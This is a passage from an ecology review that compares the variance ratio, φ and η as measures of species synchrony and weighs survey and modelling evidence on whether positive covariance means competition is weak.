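| Two opposites, one much more variable | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.72 | −1.00 |

VR is above 1 exactly when φ is above its value under independence, because the two differ only by a fixed factor. The sign of η can differ from both. With species D added to the example, the covariances of A, B, C and D with the rest of the community are 2, 2, −2 and −2. These sum to zero, so VR is 1. η first divides each covariance by the standard deviations of that species and of the rest of the community, which gives correlations of 0.71, 0.89, −0.55 and −0.32. These do not sum to zero.

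In the community with one dominant species, all three indices miss most of the synchrony. The nine small species are perfectly correlated with one another, but for each of them "the rest of the community" is almost entirely the dominant species. The average pairwise correlation is 0.8, so a table of correlations would be more informative.

The last row shows that an η of −1 does not guarantee a steady total. The smaller species always moves in the opposite direction to the larger one but can cancel only a fifth of its fluctuations, so the total still has a standard deviation of 40. Picó and colleagues found a few real communities of this kind, each with few species, one of which dominated the total.

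### Testing φ on a coral reef

We cannot tell from a φ of 0.3 alone whether the species are synchronous. Shuffling each species' years independently, as for VR, gives the values φ would take by chance with the same variances. Shuffling does not change any species' standard deviation, so φ remains a fixed multiple of VR and both have the same p-value, 0.25 for A, B and C.

Edwards, Charendoff and colleagues applied this test at Palmyra Atoll, 1,600 km south of Hawaii, in *Portfolio Effects and Synchrony in Coral Communities* (2026). Divers photographed 15 permanent plots, each ten metres square, once a year from 2013 to 2021. The team combined the photographs into three-dimensional models and identified what lay under 25 random points per square metre to estimate the cover of 34 types of coral. They divided the record in two because an outbreak of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral,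 began in 2017. Average coral cover fell from 28.7% in 2017 to 14.8% in 2019.

For each site and period, they calculated φ and compared it with the values from 10,000 shuffled records. A φ above the middle 95% of those values indicated positive covariance on balance, and a φ below it indicated negative covariance.

| | 2013–2017 | 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys per site | 5 | 4 |
| Range of φ across sites | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.15 to 0.88 |
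| Sites above the chance range | 2 | 11 |
| Sites within it | 13 | 4 |
| Sites below it | 0 | 0 |

φ needs its own baseline in each community, as two sites in the second period show. At one, φ was 0.47, but the chance range was 0.19 to 0.50, so the result was not significant. At the other, φ was only 0.29, but the chance range was 0.01 to 0.25, so the result was significant. The first site probably had a few corals that accounted for most of the fluctuation, which raises φ even if the corals fluctuate independently.

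Edwards and colleagues conclude that coral cover stayed steady before the outbreak because different corals fluctuated at random, without consistently offsetting one another. The data fit that explanation but do not rule out compensation. With only five surveys, random fluctuations often cancel almost completely, so the range of φ expected by chance extended nearly to zero. At seven of the 15 sites, φ would have had to fall below about 0.01 to count as evidence of negative covariance.

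The evidence for synchrony after 2017 is much stronger, but it mostly reflects a single starfish outbreak that reduced nearly all the common corals at once. Four surveys cannot show whether those corals also rise and fall together in ordinary years. The 11 significant sites are not independent confirmations either, since the same outbreak affected the whole atoll.

### Which index answers which question

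Readers can recover VR if a study reports both φ and its value under independence. Also reporting η shows whether the typical species fluctuates with the rest. The values under independence given below are long-run averages, and values calculated from short records can differ greatly from them.

| | VR | φ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 to (sum of standard deviations)² ÷ sum of variances, which is at most S | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
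| Value under independence | 1 | Sum of variances ÷ (sum of standard deviations)²; 1/S if variances are equal | 0 |
| Effect of adding species at the same positive correlation | Rises without limit | Falls towards the average correlation | Rises towards the square root of the average correlation |
| Question it answers | Does the total vary more or less than it would if the species were independent? | How close is the total's variance to what perfect synchrony would produce? | Does the typical species rise and fall with the rest of the community? |

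## What surveys of real communities found

Telling whether species usually rise and fall together requires records from many communities, because a single meadow or lake may be unusual. Houlahan and colleagues compared many communities in their 2007 paper, *Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities*. They expected covariances between species to be mostly negative if competition dominates and mostly positive if weather does.

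### The count from 41 communities

The survey used 41 long-term records of plants and animals from different taxonomic groups and at a range of spatial scales. According to Gonzalez and Loreau, it summarised each record by its variance ratio (VR). VR has no units, so a dataset with counts in the thousands does not outweigh one with plant cover in percentages. Its maximum differs between communities, so the easiest result to compare is whether each ratio is above or below 1.

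Gonzalez and Loreau counted 31 communities with positive covariance, which leaves ten (24%) without it. Their review describes the 31 variance ratios as greater than zero, but a variance ratio is never negative, so the figure must refer to ratios above 1 or covariances above zero. Houlahan and colleagues concluded that abiotic factors such as temperature and precipitation drive year-to-year changes in abundance more than competition does.

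This conclusion combines an observation, that positive covariance is the norm, with an inference about its cause. In 2008, Ranta and colleagues used simulated communities to dispute the inference, and Houlahan's team answered them in *The utility of covariances*. The observation is easier to check because other ecologists can repeat the count with new data.

Gonzalez and Loreau criticised the count because the survey did not test whether each ratio differed from what chance would produce. But chance is a poor explanation for the overall result. If communities of independent species were equally likely to have a VR above or below 1, the probability of at least 31 out of 41 being above 1 would be about 0.07%. The true probability is lower, because VR has a longer tail above 1 than below it, so slightly fewer than half of independent communities exceed 1.

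The missing tests matter more for individual communities, because without them we cannot tell how many of the 31 were clearly synchronous, or whether any of the other ten clearly compensated. The 41 records may also not all be independent evidence about nature in general. Some came from Portal, a research site in the Arizona desert, and communities at one site share the same droughts and wet years.

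### Later surveys and their baselines

Three later surveys compared real communities with some model of species fluctuating independently. Vasseur, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Synchronous dynamics of zooplankton competitors prevail in temperate lake ecosystems*, studied small crustaceans that drift in lakes. Korňan, Svitok and Krištín (2019), in *Null model analyses of temporal patterns of bird assemblages*, analysed censuses of breeding birds, which they say the 2007 survey left out. Picó and colleagues covered land vertebrates.

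| Survey | Records | Length | Share synchronous | Share expected if species are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasseur and colleagues | 58 sites in 54 lakes | Mean of 17 years | 85.8% of combinations of site, date and timescale | 50% |
| Korňan and colleagues | 19 bird assemblages | 10 to 57 years | 61% of tests on abundance, counting only significant results | A few per cent |
| Picó and colleagues | 124 communities | Mean of 22 years | 83.9% of communities | About 50% |

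The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three groups of animals. In all three surveys, though, synchrony was much more common than would be expected if species fluctuated independently.

The lake data are the most detailed. Monitoring teams sampled the water many times a year, identified the crustaceans to species and counted from 250 to more than 1,000 individuals in each sample. The average site had 27 species. Vasseur and colleagues analysed each record with wavelets, which are short bursts of waves that can be moved along a series. They can be stretched to pick out slow changes around a given date or squeezed to pick out fast ones.

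The measure of synchrony for each date and timescale was the size of the whole community's fluctuations divided by the sum of the sizes of the individual species' fluctuations. It ranges from 0, when the species' fluctuations cancel out completely, to 1, when they are perfectly synchronized. It is similar to √φ, but √φ gives a single value for the whole record.

To estimate the ratio for independent species, they shifted each species' waves forwards or backwards by a random amount and recalculated the ratio, 1,000 times for every combination of site, date and timescale. They called a combination synchronous if the real ratio was above the median of the random ones and compensatory if it was below, so independent species would count as compensatory half the time. In the real data, 14.2% of combinations were compensatory, including those only slightly below the median.

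At timescales close to one year, synchrony was almost universal. Lakes warm and cool with the seasons, and food and predators change too, so most species become abundant at similar times of year. Vasseur and colleagues found no combination of date and timescale at which compensation was significantly more common across the lakes than expected by chance. This was true even within a growing season, where resource competition should be easier to see, and over several years, when the replacement of one species by another should show up.

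Some regions did have periods of compensation lasting several years. The Sudbury lakes and the Experimental Lakes Area, two groups of lakes in Ontario, both had them, but at different times. Vasseur and colleagues suggest that compensation has local causes, while the causes of synchrony act over much larger areas. They also warn that competition may be intense for only a short part of the year, and that most of the monitoring programmes may have sampled too seldom to detect it.

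The study has about 1.1 million combinations of site, date and timescale, but they are far from independent. The dates are only ten days apart, neighbouring timescales overlap, and many of the lakes are close together. Five of the sites are in one lake, Okeechobee in Florida. The 85.8% describes these lakes well, but it is a less precise estimate for lakes in general than the number of combinations makes it seem.

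Picó and colleagues checked over 300 studies and kept those that had followed at least two species every year, with consistent methods, for ten years or more. For comparison, they simulated communities of 2 to 50 species with pairwise correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. Most real communities had higher φ and η than simulated communities with the same number of species.

That comparison is weak evidence about any one community, because chance correlations largely averaged out over the 200-year simulated records but had less time to do so in the real ones, which were 22 years long on average. The sign of η is more useful, because chance should make it positive about as often as negative. The percentages that Picó and colleagues report imply that it was positive in 104 communities and negative in 20.

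For birds, the results depend on whether the test uses abundance or only presence. Korňan and colleagues analyzed censuses in which observers mapped the territories of breeding pairs, mostly in European forests. When they used only the presence or absence of each species in each year, 61% of their tests showed no significant pattern, 20% showed that species tended to occur in the same years, and 19% showed that they tended to occur in different years. When they used the number of territories, only 6% showed no significant pattern and 33% showed a negative association between species.

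Korňan and colleagues tested each assemblage six times for abundance, with different combinations of index and null model, so a third of the tests is not the same as a third of the assemblages. It is also suspicious that 94% of these tests were significant, some positive and some negative. The null models may have exaggerated both kinds of result by breaking up slow changes in abundance, as full shuffling does. It is harder to explain this way why positive results outnumbered negative ones, because autocorrelation alone does not favour either sign.

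### Weak synchrony and steady totals

Synchrony can be weak even when a survey finds it nearly everywhere, as the largest plant survey illustrates. In *Synchrony matters more than species richness in plant community stability*, Valencia, de Bello and colleagues (2020) combined 79 datasets from around the world, covering 7,788 plots of natural or semi-natural vegetation with at least six years of annual records.

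Valencia and colleagues' main index was logV, the logarithm of VR, which is zero when VR is 1. It averaged −0.02 across the real plots and −0.08 in a null model that broke the links between species, a highly significant difference. The plants were therefore more synchronous than expected by chance, even though the average of −0.02 would on its own suggest very slight compensation.

The baseline is below zero because of the logarithm. VR averages 1 if species are independent, but the natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, while that of 1.5 is only 0.41. Under Schluter's chi-squared approximation, the expected logarithm in a record of N years is roughly −1/N, which is −0.08 for 12 years. An ecologist who compared the real average with zero instead of this baseline would get the sign of the difference wrong.

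The small difference between −0.02 and −0.08 means that the total varied about 6% more in a typical plot than it would have if the species were independent. In a plot with ten equally variable species, an average correlation of less than 0.01 between pairs would be enough to produce this difference. Valencia and colleagues conclude that synchrony is more common in natural vegetation than independent or opposing fluctuations. Their averages support a weaker conclusion, that plants tend slightly towards synchrony. Individual plots may differ widely from the average in either direction.

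The strength of synchrony varied widely among the lakes. It was strongest near the one-year timescale and usually weaker at shorter and longer ones. Synchrony was already more common than compensation at ratios of about 0.35, where the community's fluctuations are 35% as large as they would be in perfect synchrony and their variance is about an eighth as large. So a lake can count as synchronous even if most of its species' fluctuations cancel out.

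Picó and colleagues found the same combination in vertebrates by plotting φ against η.

| Average correlation (η) | Effect on the total (φ) | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Much of the species' variability cancels out | 46.0% |
| Positive | Less of it cancels out | 37.9% |
| Negative | Much of it cancels out | Rare |
| Negative | Less of it cancels out | A few |

The third row is the classic case of compensation, in which opposing fluctuations keep the total steady. Both kinds of negative correlation together made up only 16.1% of the communities, so this case was less than half as common as either of the first two. The combination in the first row was especially common where researchers had counted many species.

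### Predicting which totals are steady

The title of the paper by Valencia and colleagues says that synchrony "matters more" than the number of species. This claim is about differences between plots and does not depend on whether synchrony is common. For example, if every meadow in a region had a VR between 0.3 and 0.9, all of them would show compensation. If their species were equally variable, the meadows with the lowest ratios would still have the steadiest totals, so synchrony would predict instability very well even though no meadow was synchronous.

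Lower synchrony was significantly associated with a more stable total in 71% of the 79 datasets, and a higher number of species was in 29%. Across all the plots, synchrony accounted for 19% of the variation in stability and the number of species for 6%.

| Relationship | Variation explained in the real plots | Variation explained in the null model |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrony and stability | 19.1% | 2.1% |
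| Number of species and stability | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| Number of species and synchrony | 2.4% | 8.2% |

Part of the first relationship is arithmetic, as it was for φ on the Australian reefs. The null model shows how much this arithmetic contributes when synchrony differs between plots only by chance. The figure for the real plots is much larger, which suggests that the plots differ in how far their species rise and fall together, and that these differences noticeably affect the total.

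The second row shows that the number of species mattered less than it would have if the species had fluctuated independently. Synchrony can have this effect because fluctuations cancel out less when averaged if species rise and fall together.

Valencia and colleagues found that plots with more species were significantly less synchronous in only 8% of the datasets. Many ecologists had expected lower synchrony to make species-rich vegetation more stable. Overall, plots with more species were slightly more synchronous on the study's main index, but the sign of this relationship depends on the index, as it does for the vertebrates.

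Even so, at 19%, most of the differences in stability remain unexplained. Plots also differ in how variable their individual species are and in which species dominate. For vertebrates, Picó and colleagues found that communities of longer-lived species tended to be steadier and that removing long-term trends weakened the link between synchrony and stability.

Management also affected synchrony in the plant data, where many of the plots belonged to experiments. Adding fertiliser or fencing out grazing animals reduced synchrony, while heavier grazing increased it. A survey's average synchrony therefore depends partly on how people have managed the land.

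### Where species do compensate

In one set of grasslands, compensation was the more common result. In *Biotic mechanisms of community stability shift along a precipitation gradient*, Hallett, Hsu and colleagues (2014) calculated VR for nine sites in North America with at least nine years of data. They left out datasets in which plant cover had to add up to 100%, because a fixed total forces negative covariances. They then tested each ratio with 10,000 cyclic shifts. VR was significantly below 1 at five of the nine sites.

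VR was lower at sites where rainfall varied more from year to year. This variation accounted for 37% of the differences in VR between sites, while average rainfall had no clear relationship with VR. Hallett and colleagues suggest that wet and dry years favour different competitors in places such as the arid Southwest and California's Mediterranean climate. The pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from nine sites with a p-value of 0.05, and one or two more sites could strengthen or remove it. But it might help explain why surveys disagree, since a survey of mostly dry grasslands with unpredictable rainfall would find more compensation than a survey of mostly wet grasslands with reliable rainfall.

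In these grasslands, VR can fall below 1 when a few common species compensate for one another, even if many rare species fluctuate in synchrony. The few dominant plants account for most of the variance, so they largely determine VR. At Jasper Ridge in California, the dominant species fluctuated very differently from each other, yet most species did better in wetter years. In an experiment on Colorado's shortgrass steppe, removing the dominant plants left species with more positive covariance, because rare species tended to appear together in wet years.

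Rainfall also drove the best-known case from Asia. Gonzalez and Loreau describe how Bai and colleagues (2004) analysed 24 years of plant biomass from Inner Mongolian grassland. Bunchgrasses, grasses that spread by underground stems, broad-leaved herbs and other perennials responded differently to rainfall between January and July. Their gains and losses partly offset one another, which steadied the total biomass. As with the ducks and wading birds at the French reserve, this pattern could arise without competition.

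Planted grasslands provide better control. Gonzalez and Loreau cite an experiment by Tilman and colleagues (2006) with 207 plots in Minnesota, where researchers chose how many species to plant. Negative correlations between species helped steady the total. Because the plots shared the same weather and soil, differences between them are easier to attribute to the plants.

The clearest evidence of competition comes from desert rodents. At Portal, ecologists fenced off plots and removed three dominant species of kangaroo rat. If only competition had been holding back the remaining rodents, they should have increased and eaten the seeds that the kangaroo rats left. Ernest and Brown found that none of the resident species made up for the loss for nearly 20 years. From 1995, a pocket mouse new to the site colonised the plots. According to Gonzalez and Loreau, it made up for 66% of the energy that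 the kangaroo rats would have used each year.

The experiment shows that one species can take over another's resources, though this may depend on a suitable species arriving from elsewhere. Compensation was strong between 1996 and 2010 but has since broken down. A 10- or 15-year record from these plots could have shown no compensation, strong compensation or its loss, depending on when the record began.

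It is also a different kind of event from the fluctuations that Houlahan and colleagues studied. Gonzalez and Loreau use "compensation" for a community's adjustment to a lasting change, such as the loss of a species, and "compensatory dynamics" for repeated gains and losses. The pocket mouse is mainly an example of compensation. The two can occur separately. For example, a community might replace a lost species completely while its members continue to rise and fall together from year to year.

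Still, Gonzalez and Loreau considered it a weakness that the 2007 survey used other data from Portal but left out the small mammals. Adding that community could not have changed the overall result, since at least 31 of 42 communities (74%) would still have been positive. The omission matters more as a warning that the records used in a survey may not show competition at a site, even when ecologists have good evidence of it. Picó and colleagues later included the Portal rodents.

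Pollution changed the covariances between species in some lakes. Researchers acidified one basin of Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin and left the other as a comparison. Some pairs of crustacean species that rose and fell together in the untreated basin moved in opposite directions in the acidified one. The zooplankton as a whole showed neither synchrony nor compensation, so a single ratio for the whole community would not have shown the change.

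In another acidified lake, 302S, the result depended on the kind of organism. VR was below 1 for algae and rotifers, which are microscopic animals, but above 1 for the same groups in an untreated lake nearby. VR was close to 1 for crustaceans and fish, which lost species and declined in total biomass. The researchers suggested that the algae and rotifers could compensate because they had many species, grew quickly and spread easily. The larger animals had fewer species available to replace those that the acid harmed.

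However, acidity does not always produce compensation, and reducing it can produce synchrony. As the lakes around Sudbury recovered from acid pollution after about 1984, their zooplankton became more synchronous on timescales longer than a year. Vasseur and colleagues suggest that acid-sensitive species increased without a matching decline in acid-tolerant ones.

Laboratory experiments can produce compensation more reliably. Descamps-Julien and Gonzalez (2005) grew two species of diatom, a kind of alga, that competed for silica. When they made the temperature rise and fall at a suitable rate, conditions favoured each species in turn and their abundances fluctuated out of step. The experiment shows that competition and a changing environment can together produce compensation, but not how often natural conditions provide the right combination of species and temperature changes.

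Some published examples of compensation may also be false positives. Solow and Duplisea (2007) analysed records of several fish species from a fishery and found that compensation appeared significant under an ordinary shuffling test, but not under one that preserved autocorrelation. Reports of compensation therefore need the same careful baseline as reports of synchrony.

### Which species get counted

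Most of these surveys rely on records made for other purposes, and the counting method affects which species are recorded together. For example, a botanist records plants, a net catches zooplankton and a bird observer maps territories. Picó and colleagues point out that species similar enough to count by one method may also respond similarly to the environment, which would make synchrony look more common than it is across all the species at a site.

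They expected the problem to be worst in communities with few species, because short lists are more likely to contain only close relatives. But positive covariance also predominated in communities with many species, so short lists are less likely to explain the whole result, although even a long list may cover only one group, such as birds.

Similar species should also compete more strongly, because they tend to need the same food or nesting sites. Analyzing them together could therefore reveal compensation that would be hard to see in a more varied group. Korňan and colleagues tested this by dividing birds into guilds, groups of species that feed in similar ways, such as by picking insects from leaves or climbing trunks to find them. If competition within guilds drove the fluctuations, negative associations should have been more common there.

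| Association in tests of abundance | Whole assemblages | Feeding guilds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 61% | 58% |
| Not significant | 6% | 22% |
| Negative | 33% | 20% |

Negative results, which would indicate compensation, were less common when breeding birds were analysed within guilds. Smaller groups give a test less power, which explains some of the increase in non-significant results. But positive results hardly fell, so the balance moved further towards synchrony. At least for breeding birds, mixing guilds does not explain why the expected compensation was missing.

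Compensation may also occur between guilds. Barraquand and colleagues recommend looking for it more often between functional groups, which differ in their ecological roles, than within them. The opposing responses of different kinds of plants in Inner Mongolia fit this advice. A survey limited to similar species would miss such cases, as would one that treated insects and the birds that eat them as separate communities. But predator and prey numbers can also move in opposite directions, so if a survey includes both, the covariance is no longer a test of competition alone.

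Using one method also exposes the counts of all the species to the shared errors described earlier. For example, a net that filters less water than usual makes every kind of zooplankton seem scarce. It would help to repeat the surveys using only sites where field teams recorded their effort and checked some counts independently.

The evidence is also uneven across groups and places. The three largest surveys after 2007 cover plants, lake crustaceans and land vertebrates, but not fungi, soil animals or marine life. Seventeen of Korňan and colleagues' 19 bird assemblages are in Europe, and the other two are in North America. All but two of the 54 lakes are in temperate regions, where cold winters and warm summers give most species a similar yearly cycle. Tropical lakes with weaker seasons might have less synchrony at the one-year timescale.

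These gaps limit how far the 2007 result applies, but they do not reverse it. A bias towards similar species could raise the proportion of synchronous communities, but if most communities were compensating, only a very strong bias could produce the 84% with positive correlations that Picó and colleagues found. The strength of synchrony is less certain in the plant data, because the average was only slightly above the chance level and shared counting errors of a few per cent could account for the difference.

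## Whether positive covariance means weak competition

Houlahan and colleagues inferred a cause from the sign of a covariance, in three steps:

1. Strong competition makes the covariances between species negative on balance.
2. In most real communities, the covariances are positive on balance.
3. So competition matters less than weather and other outside conditions in changing abundances from year to year.

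Later surveys support the second step, at least for the groups of organisms they covered. The first step holds only if nothing else outweighs the effect of competition on the covariances. The third step also assumes that competition strong enough to matter will cause visible changes in abundance from year to year. That assumption can fail, because a competitor can keep another species permanently scarce while the weather causes nearly all the yearly changes.

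### Competitors that rise together

In *Detecting compensatory dynamics in competitive communities under environmental forcing*, Ranta, Kaitala and colleagues (2008) used simulated communities to test whether negative covariance indicates competition. Some strongly competitive communities had no net negative covariance, while some communities without competition did. They concluded that ecologists need detailed knowledge of the species and their environment before they can use covariance to measure competition, and suggested modelling competition explicitly instead.

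A standard model of competition shows how both results can arise. In the version that Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, analysed, the growth of species A over a year is

growth of A = r × [1 − (A + βB)/K] + effect of the weather on A,

where growth is the change in the logarithm of abundance, r is the maximum growth rate and K is the abundance that A would reach alone. The strength of competition is β, which compares how much an individual of B slows A's growth with how much another individual of A does. At β = 0 the species do not compete, and they can coexist stably only if β is below 1. The full model also includes chance births and deaths.

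Suppose A and B have the same K, the same sensitivity to weather and an r of 0.5. For small fluctuations and no chance births or deaths, the model gives these results:

| Competition (β) | Correlation between weather effects | Correlation between abundances | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.76 |

In the second row, competition holds each species at two thirds of the abundance it would reach alone, yet the two still rise and fall together. The last two rows have the same correlation and VR, although the species compete in only one of them, so no index based on these covariances could distinguish the two cases.

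Competition lowers the covariance in this example from 0.80 to 0.57 when the weather effects have a correlation of 0.80. The stronger the competition, the more alike the species' responses to weather must be for their abundances to covary positively. The correlation between weather effects must exceed 0.15 when β is 0.2, 0.42 when it is 0.5 and 0.87 when it is 0.9. Positive covariance is therefore hard to reconcile with very strong competition unless the species respond almost identically to the weather. A survey of abundances does not measure the correlation between weather effects, and similar species are likely both to compete and to respond alike.

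Loreau and de Mazancourt found that stronger competition often lowers the sum of the covariances but can raise it, for example if a community has few species that grow fast and compete weakly.

Competition also changes how much each species fluctuates. In one simulation of two species that responded independently to the weather, strong competition lowered the correlation between their abundances from 0.02 to −0.74 but made each species fluctuate more. The coefficient of variation of their total abundance rose from 2.8% to 4.3%. So a VR below 1 does not mean that total abundance is steadier than it would be without competition.

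### The reply and what survives

Ranta's team judged the method to be "of limited practical value" for detecting competition. Houlahan's team answered in *The utility of covariances*, which separates three questions: what it shows if some strongly competitive communities lack negative covariance, what it shows if negative covariance can occur without competition, and what these results imply about the method in general. Ranta's team responded with a further note, *The structure and strength of environmental variation modulate covariance patterns*, whose title restates their main objection.

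The questions should be kept separate because a simulation can show that something is possible without showing how often it happens in nature. Suppose we treat negative covariance as a test for strong competition. Like a medical test, it can be useful even if it misses some cases and raises some false alarms, as long as we know how often it does each. Ten of the 41 communities in the 2007 survey, or 24%, did not have positive covariance. Our estimate of the share that are strongly competitive then depends on the test's two error rates, for which the table uses invented values.

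| Strongly competitive communities that test positive | Other communities that test positive | Implied share of strongly competitive communities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 23% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% |
| 30% | 10% | 72% |

The same survey result could mean that strong competition is fairly rare or that it is the norm. We cannot determine which row is closest to the truth from the signs of 41 covariances.

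Ranta's team is therefore right that we cannot infer the cause of the covariance in any one community from its sign. We also cannot use the sign to infer how common strong competition is without knowing how similarly species respond to their environment. The rarity of negative covariance still supports a weaker form of the 2007 argument, because negative covariance should be common if competition usually dominated yearly fluctuations. Competition could still be strong, but something else usually has a larger influence, most likely shared conditions, although shared counting errors may contribute.

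### A community of identical competitors

The dispute also concerns what to compare real communities with. In 2008 Loreau and de Mazancourt proposed replacing the baseline of independent species with the neutral model that Gonzalez and Loreau describe, in which the community's total size can vary. In simplified form,

growth of species i = r × (1 − total/K) + effect of the weather + chance births and deaths in species i.

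The first term is density dependence, which slows the growth of every species when the community is crowded. It depends only on the community's total size, because a neighbour has the same effect whatever its species. The weather also affects every species equally. Only the last term differs between species, and it is smaller in larger populations because chance differences between individuals average out.

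These assumptions determine how closely growth rates should match. Suppose the first two terms together have a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of roughly 20% a year), and the chance term has a variance of 1/N, where N is the number of individuals in the species.

| Individuals per species | Correlation between growth rates | φ of growth rates for ten species |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
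| 100 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If growth rates were independent, φ would be 0.10. Individuals in this model compete as strongly with other species as with their own, so weak competition does not cause the synchrony.

Abundances are harder to predict than growth rates, because chance gradually changes each species' share of the community. Suppose a community of two species averages 1,000 individuals with a standard deviation of 200, and each species averages half the total. If the shares never changed, each species would have a standard deviation of 100 and their covariance would be 10,000. Changes in the shares reduce the covariance, because one species' share can grow only if the other's shrinks. The covariance stays positive if the standard deviation of the shares is below about ten percentage points. These changes accumulate, so the covariance depends partly on the length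 of the record. Loreau and de Mazancourt therefore recommended studying growth rates.

The positive covariance that Gonzalez and Loreau report for this model undermines the first step of the 2007 argument. The survey was originally meant to test Hubbell's constant total, and its results are still good evidence against that, but not against competition or neutral models in which the total varies.

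Real species are unlikely to fluctuate independently. They would do so only if the weather had no common effect on them and they did not affect one another, or if these influences happened to cancel out. Rejecting independence therefore tells us little about why species fluctuate together. But VR = 1 is still the right reference point for measuring how much the covariances add to or subtract from the variance of the total. A neutral model is suited to testing whether species differ in ecologically important ways. If they do, their synchrony might be positive but lower than the model predicts.

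The neutral baseline is harder to use because researchers must first estimate its parameters for each community. Gonzalez and Loreau knew of no study that had done this to measure compensation driven by the environment. The baseline also depends on which influences the model includes. In *Species abundance dynamics* (2008), Crispin Mutshinda's team fitted British light-trap records of moths with a neutral model that let community size vary but left out environmental variation. The model fitted badly and needed impossible parameter values, because the moths fluctuated more than it allowed.

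Kalyuzhny, Seri and colleagues (2014), in *Niche versus neutrality*, also found that environmental variation was the main influence on the dynamics of two very different systems. They argued that existing theories could not explain this, whether neutral, based on fixed differences between species, or a hybrid of the two.

### Estimating competition from the record

Models fitted to survey data use the order of events, which a covariance ignores. They typically predict a species' abundance from its own and other species' abundances the year before. If species A's population tends to grow slowly after years when species B was common, this is evidence that B suppresses A. If both species are often more abundant than predicted in the same year, this suggests that they respond similarly to the environment.

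*What drives community dynamics?* (Mutshinda, O'Hara and Woiwod, 2009) used a model to divide the fluctuations of several kinds of communities, including moths, into effects of the environment, competition within species and interactions between species. Environmental variation had the largest effect and tended to synchronize the species. Competition within species also limited population growth to varying degrees, but interactions between species generally had only minor effects.

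This study brought together researchers from both sides of the earlier dispute. O'Hara had worked on Ranta's simulations, and Woiwod had signed the reply from Houlahan's team. They used the kind of explicit model that Ranta's team had recommended, and their results supported the conclusion that Houlahan's team had drawn from covariances.

This approach may still underestimate competition. If A and B compete for the same seeds within one summer, A may do badly in a year when B does well. In a model with yearly steps, this could look like opposite responses to the weather. However, Mutshinda and colleagues found mostly similar responses, so any competition hidden this way was too weak to reverse the overall pattern.

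Estimating so many relationships also requires a lot of data. For 20 species, there are 380 possible effects of one species on another and 190 covariances between their responses to the environment. Ruiz-Moreno, Emslie and Connolly (2024), in *High response diversity and conspecific density-dependence, not species interactions, drive dynamics*, fitted models to 11 years of fish counts from 41 reefs on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, for the 20 and the 40 species that divers recorded most consistently. To make the estimates manageable, they assumed that a few unmeasured environmental influences explained most of the shared fluctuations, and that most interactions between species were close to zero, though some could be strong.

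They found that interactions between species were negligible compared with each species' effect on itself. The fish species also responded differently to the environment, which drove changes in their relative abundances. The starting assumption about weak interactions somewhat favours this result. With up to 39 possible competitors for each fish species, many effects too small to detect individually could still add up.

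Ruiz-Moreno and colleagues cite similar findings for moths, birds, rodents, crustaceans, temperate fish and marine microorganisms. They cite one study, Almaraz and Oro (2011), as a contrary case.

### Removing one cause at a time

In *Environmental responses, not species interactions, determine synchrony of dominant species* (2017), Tredennick, de Mazancourt and colleagues used models of five semiarid plant communities in the western United States to test directly how much synchrony would change without competition. Estimating that competition is weak does not show this. Field workers had mapped every plant in permanent one-square-metre plots every year for 19 to 41 years. The maps show which plants survived, how much they grew, where new ones appeared and how close their neighbours were, so they provide evidence of competition between individual plants that total counts do not.

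Tredennick's team used the maps to estimate how survival, growth and the arrival of new plants depended on crowding by each species and on the year. Differences between years represented environmental variation. They then simulated each community and removed one influence at a time:

- For competition between species, they set the effects of crowding by other species to zero but kept crowding within species.
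- For environmental variation, they made every year the same.
- For demographic chance (random differences in which individuals survive and reproduce), they replaced the simulation of individual plants with one that treats populations as very large.

They measured synchrony as φ, calculated from yearly growth rates. It averaged 0.62 with environmental variation and 0.43 without it. Removing competition changed φ by at most 5% at any site, and removing demographic chance raised it by an average of 6%. From a φ of 0.62, those changes would be about 0.03 and 0.04. For each site, the table shows φ in the original data and the effect of removing environmental variation.

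| Site | Species | Observed φ of growth rates | Observed φ of plant cover | Change in simulated φ without environmental variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | −40% |
| Arizona | 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | −33% |
| Kansas | 3 | 0.54 | 0.15 | −48% |
| Montana | 4 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −39% |
| Idaho | 4 | 0.36 | 0.18 | +9% |

With so few species, independent fluctuations would give an average φ of at least 0.37, so the average of 0.43 in a constant environment is at most 0.06 above that baseline. Environmental variation therefore accounts for roughly three quarters or more of the synchrony above the baseline.

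Idaho seems to be an exception because of one shrub, three-tip sagebrush. Without environmental variation between years, the shrub became much rarer in the simulations and could no longer recover from low numbers, so the simulations with and without variation represented two different communities. When the researchers left the shrub out of all the simulations, removing this variation reduced synchrony in Idaho too.

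The Kansas data show that abundances can be misleading about competition. In the fitted model, competition had almost no effect on the synchrony of growth rates, and environmental variation increased it. Yet φ for plant cover was 0.15, so VR can be at most 3 × 0.15 = 0.45, and the covariances were clearly negative on balance, which would lead an ecologist using the 2007 argument to suspect strong competition. In Idaho, competition also had little effect, although VR for cover was at most 0.72. Cover reflects many past years, so slow changes in opposite directions can produce negative covariance even if the species usually have good and bad years together.

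Tredennick and colleagues point out that the species they studied overlap little in their needs and compete weakly. Removing weak competition should change synchrony little. Their results suggest that weather synchronizes the dominant plants at these sites, but not that strong competition would have no effect. In experiments by Gross and colleagues, species that grew together were less synchronous than the same species in separate plots. An experimenter can plant strong competitors together, but in natural grassland one may have displaced the other long before a survey begins.

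Removing competition in a simulation also may not show how plants would behave if grown without competitors, because Tredennick's team could not rule out that competition had influenced other estimates in their models. They studied only two to four common species at each site and did not include herbivores.

Synchrony also depended on plot size. Simulated plots of one square metre held an average of 17 plants, while plots of 25 square metres held 357. In the smaller plots, chance variation in births and deaths partly hid the species' shared response to the environment, which lowered synchrony. So two surveys of the same grassland could find different levels of synchrony only because one used larger plots.

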